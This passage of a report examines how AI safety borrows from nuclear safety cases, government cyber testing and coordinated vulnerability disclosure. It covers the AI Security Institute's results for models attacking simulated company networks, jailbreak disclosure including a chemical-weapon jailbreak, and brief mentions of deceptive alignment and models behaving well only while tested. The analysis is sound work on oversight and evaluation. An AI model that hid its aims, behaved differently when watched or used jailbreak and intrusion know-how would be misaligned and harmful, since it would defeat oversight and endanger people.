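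Other nuclear safety practices do not require failure rates. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) recommends robust design, technical standards and a safety culture, in which an organisation trains its staff to look for hazards and encourages them to question risky practices. These would be easier for an AI company to adopt, but without a failure rate it is hard to tell when the company has done enough.

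### Safety cases for finished models

Safety cases have become more popular in AI than probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Researchers began proposing them for advanced models in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at a publicly funded centre in York, support the idea but argue that AI safety cases leave out much of the original method.

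The critics' main complaint is that AI researchers tend to write the safety case after the model is finished, so it rests on testers having looked for dangerous abilities and not found them. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of the evidence. An equivalent case for an AI model would begin before training and might cover whether to leave dangerous biological information out of the data. Feakins and colleagues found that one published template went directly from evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. Security testers would quickly notice this gap because they put little weight on a failed attack.

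Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has raised a similar worry. He argued that safety cases would harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, from the first design decisions onwards. That answers the complaint about method, but a company that has spent heavily on a model will still be tempted to argue for releasing it. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that engineers already try to counter this bias by writing possible objections, called defeaters, into the case.

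People who borrow a method from another field can also adopt it without learning its history. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using safety cases alongside "risk cases", which concentrate on how a system could still cause harm. According to Feakins and colleagues, risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases, and authorities including the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Risk cases might still suit AI, but anyone proposing them should explain why the earlier objections do not apply.

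Feakins and colleagues are closer to AI safety than Khlaaf is. Their example of a safety case covers help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. They apply their field's rules to a danger that AI safety researchers identified. Khlaaf and Myers West regard claims about such dangers as speculative and unverifiable.

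### Navaie's code and the missing independent checks

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles for the research that supplies evidence for such cases. The code draws on nuclear regulation, aviation, medicine and the open science movement, and would require stronger evidence for claims with more serious consequences. Researchers who say that a method reduces catastrophic risk would have to let an independent team try to prove them wrong. Those who withhold information as too dangerous to publish would have to record who made the decision and when they will review it.

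Navaie, of Lancaster University, wants outsiders to be able to reconstruct and challenge a claim even if nobody can put a reliable number on it. Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but he thinks no such figure would make sense for AI alignment, which lacks failure rates, well-defined failure modes and stable systems. He does not claim that his code could certify an AI system as safe. He also mentions that an advanced model might behave well only because it is being tested, a difficulty that reactor engineers do not face.

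In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such papers that cite one is 0 to 27.8 percent. Navaie coded the papers alone and calls the result indicative. A larger study is under way.

The pilot probably understates how much checking goes on, because other teams usually replicate a paper after it is published, so the paper itself cannot cite the replication. In Navaie's second exercise, an audit of eight influential papers, three of the four groups averaged 0.75 or 1 out of 2 for independent verification, according to his table, although his summary describes the scores as near zero in every group. The audit does support him on uncertainty, since every group scored zero for keeping a structured record of what the researchers did not know. Nine of the ten pilot papers met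 the lower standard of discussing their limitations.

### Methods, vocabulary and authority

AI developers have adopted the vocabulary of nuclear safety more fully than its methods. The term "safety case" appears in company policies, while the closest adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) began as a trial spreadsheet and Navaie's code is a proposal. Some methods may never transfer completely, because a new model cannot have the operating record that a valve has. Others, such as starting a safety case before training or paying an outside team to challenge its conclusions, need only time and money, so the lack of failure data does not excuse a company for omitting them.

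The authority to decide how much risk is acceptable has changed least. In nuclear power, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, regulators set quantitative limits on risk, and an operator that cannot meet them may not run its plant. An AI developer generally chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers to determine whether the remaining risk was acceptable. This makes the judgement more explicit, but the company still makes it first. Better methods of calculating risk would not settle Khlaaf and Myers West's main objection, because a company could still choose for itself how many deaths to tolerate.

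## Government institutes that employ cyber and biology specialists

AI developers still judge for themselves whether a model is too dangerous to release, but the British and American governments now employ people who can check some of those judgements. Unlike Gryphon's biologists, whose work ended once they had answered a client's questions, a specialist on a government's staff draws a public salary, helps to choose the next question, and is still there when the next model comes out. Her employer also has its own interests, which may include good relations with the companies whose models she tests.

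### The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre

The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promotes Britain's AI industry. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes its roughly 100 staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some from British intelligence agencies. That description covers the whole institute, so it doesn't show how many of the cyber team worked in security before AI. Xander Davies, whose red team tries to get past models' safeguards, is a computer scientist who joined AISI after Harvard. AISI also has a chemical and biological team, which has advertised for a senior virologist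 to work with its researchers and help design tests.

The institute's closest partner in cybersecurity is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security and is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The two were already working together in November 2024, when *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) listed them and GCHQ as partners in a new research laboratory. The institute changed its name three months later, which DSIT (2025) called a "reset". The government said the institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to others and build on the NCSC's expertise, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. A minister's statement to the UK Parliament added the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to the list of partners.

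AISI tests the models, and the NCSC draws on the results in its advice to businesses. Businesses already consult the NCSC about passwords and software updates, and they can act on its advice about AI without having an opinion on AI safety.

### A simulated attack on a company

AISI's cyber team began in 2023 by asking chatbots questions, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at them. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack on a company takes many steps across many machines.

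AISI tries to test the whole sequence with "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network on which attacks can do no damage. The model must steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so a model that stops halfway still earns partial credit.

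AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally capable, so the result is only weak evidence that the newer version was better.

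The stronger evidence comes from another range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of equipment that runs industrial machinery. The newer version was the first model to complete it, succeeding three times in ten. The earlier version had got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI pointed out that its failure didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI was also careful about the successes. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

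### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A range shows whether a model can carry out one particular attack. To measure how fast models are improving, AISI's cyber team uses time horizons, a method that METR developed for software tasks. The tester estimates how long each task would take a human expert, runs the model on all of them, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR's curve has this form:

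P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. AISI focuses on the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which is h × 0.25^(1/b) by this formula, or a quarter of h if b is 1.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. The model may use at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) on each task. AISI keeps this limit low so it can compare old and new models, but it allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges.

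In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI declined to say whether these results marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump, and its tests could no longer settle the question. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the token limit, while GPT-5.5 solved five every time and solved the sixth when AISI lifted the limit. The formula needs some failures to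 locate the limit of a model's ability, so it cannot measure a horizon for a model that almost never fails.

Even before those two models, the estimate rested on uncertain data. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also fitted the trend to only a few models, though the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out. Choosing different tasks might have changed it more.

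Other estimates are close to AISI's. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company that tested tasks with ten security professionals, found that AI's offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The agreement suggests that the result does not depend heavily on the choice of tasks and models, but the estimates are not fully independent because all three groups used METR's method. If the time a human needs for a task is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model, all three estimates have the same flaw.

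The method's origin also complicates the idea that specialists bring stricter standards into AI safety. AISI took the doubling time it uses in its security work from the AI safety network, whose members have long cared about forecasting. Penetration testers traditionally report which attacks worked and how to stop them, and have little use for a doubling time.

### A harder range, solved at the first attempt

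After the April results, AISI thought that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The builders did not plan a route to the goal, so a model had to find its own.

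AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the cyber range, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The five hours in the headline refer to the model's fastest run; its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

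Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹²), so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably at least that reliable under the same conditions.

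| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted route | Yes | No |
| Automated defences | No | Yes |
| People defending the network | No | No |
| Model's starting point | Inside the network | Further inside than AISI intended |
| Result | Newer Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

An error in the setup let the models reach internal systems from the beginning, though without login details. AISI plans to correct this. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off. The models had no internet connection, unlike in a July test that AISI ran on the live internet. AISI also switched off one of the network's protective features for technical reasons, and nobody was watching the alerts.

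Other omissions may have made the attack harder. The simulated company had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines found on most networks. The models worked without human help, and a skilled attacker might have guided them to better results. The range also left out the cloud services that most companies now use, which could help or hinder an attacker.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the result as evidence of a rapid advance since April. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models, which might have done more with bigger budgets or better tools, but it fits this test less well because AISI doesn't yet know how often they would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

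The NCSC published its own assessment of the result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. He thought the advance significant but warned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that it also did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He described his recommendations, which included fixing flaws within hours and taking offline old systems that could not be protected, as familiar advice that had become more urgent.

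### Borrowed specialists in the United States

The American government at first relied mainly on specialists who already worked for other agencies. In November 2024, the Department of Commerce announced a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The US AI Safety Institute chaired it from within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency best known for measurement standards. The other founding members were:

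- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health.

The taskforce's members agreed to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. A virologist or weapons physicist who takes part can stay on her agency's payroll and use its equipment and secrets, as NNSA staff were already doing when they tested Claude. Her agency also decides how much time she spends on AI. The taskforce does not appear to have published any assessment under its own name, so outsiders can't tell how much joint testing its members have done.

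In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of how much their models could contribute to cyberattacks or to biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models. In September 2025, it judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to be weaker than American ones at cyber tasks and easier for attackers to hijack. Lutnick also told the center to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad, so it is supposed to represent companies whose models it tests.

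The center has much less money than its British counterpart. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the center will receive about $10 million in 2026, while the British government has backed AISI with £360 million. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the annual gap is smaller, though still wide.

Steph Guerra, who trained in biology, helped build the US government's ability to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities while she worked at NIST. In an interview with RAND (2026), she says she moved into policy after a doctorate in cancer research, and turned to biosecurity when the COVID-19 pandemic began, about six months after she started a job in the federal government. She worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy before NIST, and now works on AI and biology at RAND's Center on AI,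 Security and Technology.

Guerra says a pandemic drew her to catastrophic risk before AI did. Her RAND report of August 2026 is about events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which would interest any AI safety researcher, but her examples come from the history of public health, such as the influenza of 1918 and smallpox. The report's remedy is a defence in depth with nine layers, which she describes as a common approach in biodefence. She has moved between institutions that the AI safety network also cares about while keeping her own field's way of thinking. This is one person's account of her own career, and other biologists at NIST or RAND may have arrived by quite different routes.

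### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced a lab that would employ biologists for a different purpose. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab will use advanced AI to strengthen the country against biological threats, starting with earlier detection of new threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times reported a second objective, to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's announcement mentions preventing threats, but neither of the lab's first tasks involves testing AI models.

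The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, which pay for use of its models, and will also give access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models for biology, will collaborate on research.

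The companies' contribution is therefore nominally twice the government's, but the lab can't pay a virologist's salary with model credits. Companies also value the credits at their own prices, which are probably higher than the cost of supplying them. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year. Even at face value, its £100 million would be only about 1 percent of that.

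The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, whereas AISI is part of a ministry. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the defence science laboratory. These partners had biological expertise long before AI companies took an interest in it, and they could tell the lab when a model solves a problem that doesn't arise in real laboratories. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the lab as part of a £165 million biosecurity initiative, with the other £65 million going to surveillance and medical countermeasures. The same package gives AISI an extra £120 million.

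### Public salaries and company models

The best argument for employing specialists is that they can repeat the same tests over time. AISI could estimate a doubling time because one team tested successive models on the same tasks, while RAND's 2023 planning study produced a single result that soon went out of date. Permanent staff can also change a test when it stops being useful. AISI replaced its undefended ranges without waiting for a client to commission something harder, and then published a result that showed its own prediction was wrong.

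A government institute can also get access to models that most outsiders can't. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to News Times, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But a public institute can avoid Walsh's dilemma over who should fund uplift studies only while companies choose to cooperate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes such efforts as "fundamentally voluntary and company-dependent".

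AISI's testers will need access to future models, which gives them a reason to be tactful about current ones. Nobody has shown that AISI softened a finding to keep its access, but readers would not see anything the testers left out. AISI also has other ties to the companies. The government announced the institute's new name and a partnership with Anthropic together, as Computer Weekly reported in *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. AISI has since expanded a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, in May 2026, announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes testing for dangerous capabilities.

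People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who praised the Biosecurity Lab on Anthropic's behalf, was the prime minister's AI adviser until June 2025 (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). Such moves spread knowledge in both directions, but an official who hopes for a job at an AI company may be reluctant to annoy one.

The Biosecurity Lab's dependence on company credits is less troubling than it would be at AISI, because the lab's first tasks do not include judging the donors' models. That could change if ministers later ask its biologists whether a model is safe to release. The lab would then be assessing tools that its own research relied on and that their makers had supplied. The government could reduce this problem by leaving the testing to AISI and publishing the terms on which the companies can withdraw their support.

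Secrecy has so far been a smaller problem for the cyber team than for the nuclear specialists. AISI reported its number of runs, its costs and its setup error, while NNSA has published almost nothing about its tests of Claude. Security testers expect to be able to repeat a result, but outside testers can't repeat the Zero Energy result because they can't get a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. AISI's biologists have more reason to withhold details, because a published method for getting dangerous advice out of a model would itself be an information hazard.

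Working at an institute may also change what specialists believe. AISI studies whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, so a penetration tester there has colleagues who worry about loss of control, and she may come to agree with them. That would not make her finding that a model broke into a network any less sound, but she might choose her next tests more by her colleagues' priorities than by those of her old profession. The NCSC is useful partly because it is more detached. Haigh could tell businesses what the Zero Energy result did not prove without relying on an AI company for access to its next model, although his agency had helped to review the range.

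## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure applied to AI

AISI could safely announce that a model had broken into its Zero Energy range because the company under attack was imaginary. A tester who finds a way into software that people use has a harder decision, because an announcement would reach criminals as well as the people who could fix the flaw. Security researchers settled on coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw secret only for a limited time. In 2025, a group of researchers proposed treating flaws in AI models the same way. A year later, Anthropic was using a model to find so many software flaws that it strained the disclosure process.

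### What each step is for

The finder first reproduces the flaw and works out what an attacker could do with it, which saves the software's maker from chasing false alarms. She then tells the maker privately, so that it can begin a repair while few other people know. If the flaw affects many companies or the maker never replies, she can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between finders and companies since 1988.

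The delay before publication is a compromise. The maker would like as long as possible to fix the flaw, but its users stay exposed in the meantime, and an attacker may already know about it. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave this as a reason for its 90-day limit and said a deadline also encourages makers to work faster. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes anyway. This pressure seems to work, as *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up the release of fixes.

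An authorised organisation also gives the flaw a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that an organisation such as a hospital can check whether its machines need the fix. For example, CVE-2026-5194 is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to run a convincing fake of a bank's website. Finders often wait a few weeks after the fix before they publish full details, because an update protects only people who have installed it. Publication lets others check the repair and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

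People who find vulnerabilities also need legal protection, because probing someone else's software can break computer-crime or copyright law even when the aim is to help. Many companies therefore offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers who follow stated rules. Without that promise, honest finders may not report what they find.

### Flaws in the models themselves

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by more than 30 researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed applying this procedure to AI models. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three recommendations: a standard form for reporting flaws, safe harbours against lawsuits and account bans, and a coordination centre to pass reports between developers. Longpre said people who found a flaw either emailed the developer and heard nothing more, or shamed it on social media.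 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws), backed the proposal, though it stood to gain customers.

The old procedure works well for some flaws in AI products. If a chatbot's website lets one user read another's conversations, the developer can fix the flaw as it would on any other website. The procedure is harder to apply to problems with what a model says and does, especially jailbreaks, which are ways of bypassing a model's safeguards.

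A jailbreak may work only some of the time, which makes it hard to tell whether the developer has fixed it. If a jailbreak works in 5 percent of attempts and a repair does nothing, a tester who tries it 20 times after the repair still has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing it fail every time. Researchers who tested a disclosure procedure for AI at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024 asked participants for statistically valid reports and had an independent panel settle disputes.

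Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Unlike an ordinary software maker, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can also protect every user at once with one change. But outsiders often can't tell which version they are testing, so they may be unable to confirm the fix.

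One jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a developer that learns of it has little reason to warn its competitors. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to send a single report to many developers and coordinators. They consulted 49 experts, including staff at CERT and the main AI developers. Longpre and colleagues also surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, found that only three accepted anonymous reports, and concluded that AI was decades behind software in flaw reporting.

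Severity is perhaps the hardest part to transfer. Security researchers score software flaws out of 10, partly by whether an attacker would need a password. The severity of a jailbreak that gets advice on growing a virus depends on how much the advice would help, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her critics disagree about. Jailbreaks that help with hacking are easier to grade, and Anthropic has published a severity scale for them, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and its security partners.

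Developers have adopted the procedure unevenly. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, both used bug bounties that required an application and a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. Anthropic had a separate programme for hacking jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. This programme paid nothing, but anyone could use it without a confidentiality agreement, and researchers could publish once they had agreed the timing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

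Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work at AI safety organisations. They use a security norm to criticise AI companies, including some clients of Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI. Their criticism is better evidence that the norm has spread from security to AI than a company's announcement of a bug bounty.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. The aim was to let them find flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare.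 The partners were mostly checking their own code, so they could fix what they found without negotiating with anyone.

At first, partners had to keep their findings within the programme, a restriction Anthropic said some of them had requested (Tech Brew). In May, Anthropic began allowing them to share findings with regulators, open-source developers and the public under the usual disclosure rules (Quartz, 2026).

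Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. These projects required the full disclosure procedure. Anthropic had six security firms reproduce the model's findings, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers. It sent other findings to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The table combines the May figures in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* with Anthropic's latest figures, which include findings by other Claude models.

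| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, up from 6 percent in May. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws not yet fixed. Reporting is a bottleneck as well as checking. Of the 6,009 flaws that the firms had confirmed, Anthropic had reported only 1,862, which it blamed on a lack of capacity. Its other 3,225 reports went out without independent checks.

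### Believers, sceptics and maintainers

Several partners found Mythos Preview as useful as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic selected these partners' results, and Mozilla compared the models on different versions of the browser. Still, Mozilla had to repair the flaws it found, so it had little reason to accept false reports. AISI's tests, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated attack, are independent evidence of its hacking ability, but not of the number of flaws it found.

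The cryptographer Bruce Schneier criticized the project in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security. He called it "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that hardly anyone had fixed the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

Coordinated disclosure requires Anthropic to withhold those details for a while, so part of Schneier's complaint is about the procedure. Anthropic tries to address the complaint with a public ledger of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of each finding. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can check that the details match the hash. This stops Anthropic from rewriting the finding in the meantime, but a matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, and the dates come from Anthropic's own records.

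Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reviewed the ledger in September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202) and questions the claim that over 90 percent of reviewed findings were real. It also cites Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, where three of five findings from Mythos were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real security flaw.

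Both sides may be counting correctly. Anthropic's firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer already knows about it or considers it too unimportant to fix. They also review the most serious-looking findings first, so their success rate may not hold for the roughly 31,600 findings they haven't reviewed. Neither point explains curl's three false alarms, although results from a single project are weak evidence about a thousand others.

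The sceptics have the better case on severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56 percent of Claude's serious ratings (51.3 / 91.5). Similarly, in Anthropic's own figures from May, reviewers confirmed the rating for 62 percent. Where the headline totals of serious flaws relied on Claude's ratings, they were too high by roughly a third or more, but correcting for this would still leave thousands.

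The maintainers complained about the time it takes to read and test each report and fix the vulnerability, when they were already flooded with worthless AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, Mozilla, which has paid staff, had encouraged Anthropic during an earlier project to send everything in bulk without checking it first. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and offered $35 million in Claude credits (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In June, it joined about 20 founding members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, in Akrites, a shared response team for important open-source projects (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

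### AI shortens the deadlines

The 90-day delay makes sense only if other people are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw in an online shop and learned he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn a published fix into a working attack in half an hour, which used to take experts days.

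Project Zero responded in November by ending the extra 30 days it had allowed for users to install a fix. It will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws the company reports in January 2027. AI was therefore forcing the security profession to change its disclosure procedure while AI safety researchers were borrowing it.

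Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned, in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". Anthropic has already had trouble keeping to its longer deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in June VulnCheck found ten flaws still unpublished after 90 days, and that in November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on overdue serious flaws. The extension was probably kind to the maintainers, but a deadline puts less pressure on them if they expect it to be extended.

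### Why security researchers publish and biologists withhold

Security researchers can promise to publish the details of a flaw because those details are of limited use to attackers once most people have installed an update, and they still teach other programmers what to avoid. Researchers also allow more time when repairs are slow. Project Zero has made rare exceptions for hardware flaws, and Anthropic says it will agree on separate timetables for critical infrastructure.

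Biological vulnerabilities are much harder to fix than software flaws. If somebody published a way to make a virus more dangerous, protecting people might require developing, manufacturing and distributing a new vaccine. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. A pandemic's deaths are also permanent, whereas a company can often restore its files from a backup after a cyberattack. A biologist who agreed to publish only after a fix was available might therefore have to wait years, and the fix might never come.

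In both biology and software, secrecy protects people only while attackers can't find the information themselves. If AI models make dangerous biological knowledge easier to rediscover, withholding a paper will protect people less. But publishing it would still not produce a vaccine, so biologists would have less reason than Google's Project Zero to respond by shortening disclosure deadlines.

A jailbreak that extracts biological advice falls under both rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure made Anthropic more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its hacking abilities. Pressure may well explain the timing, but there is also a good reason to treat the two differently. A developer can block a biological jailbreak, perhaps within days, but can't take back the advice it extracted once somebody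 has published it.

This justifies keeping the model's answers secret, but not permanently banning discussion of a jailbreak that the developer has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that confidentiality agreements should cover the harmful answers and the full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. The public could then learn that a model had given dangerous advice, and how long its developer took to stop it, without seeing the advice itself.

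## Irregular and the security tests that reached real companies in 2026

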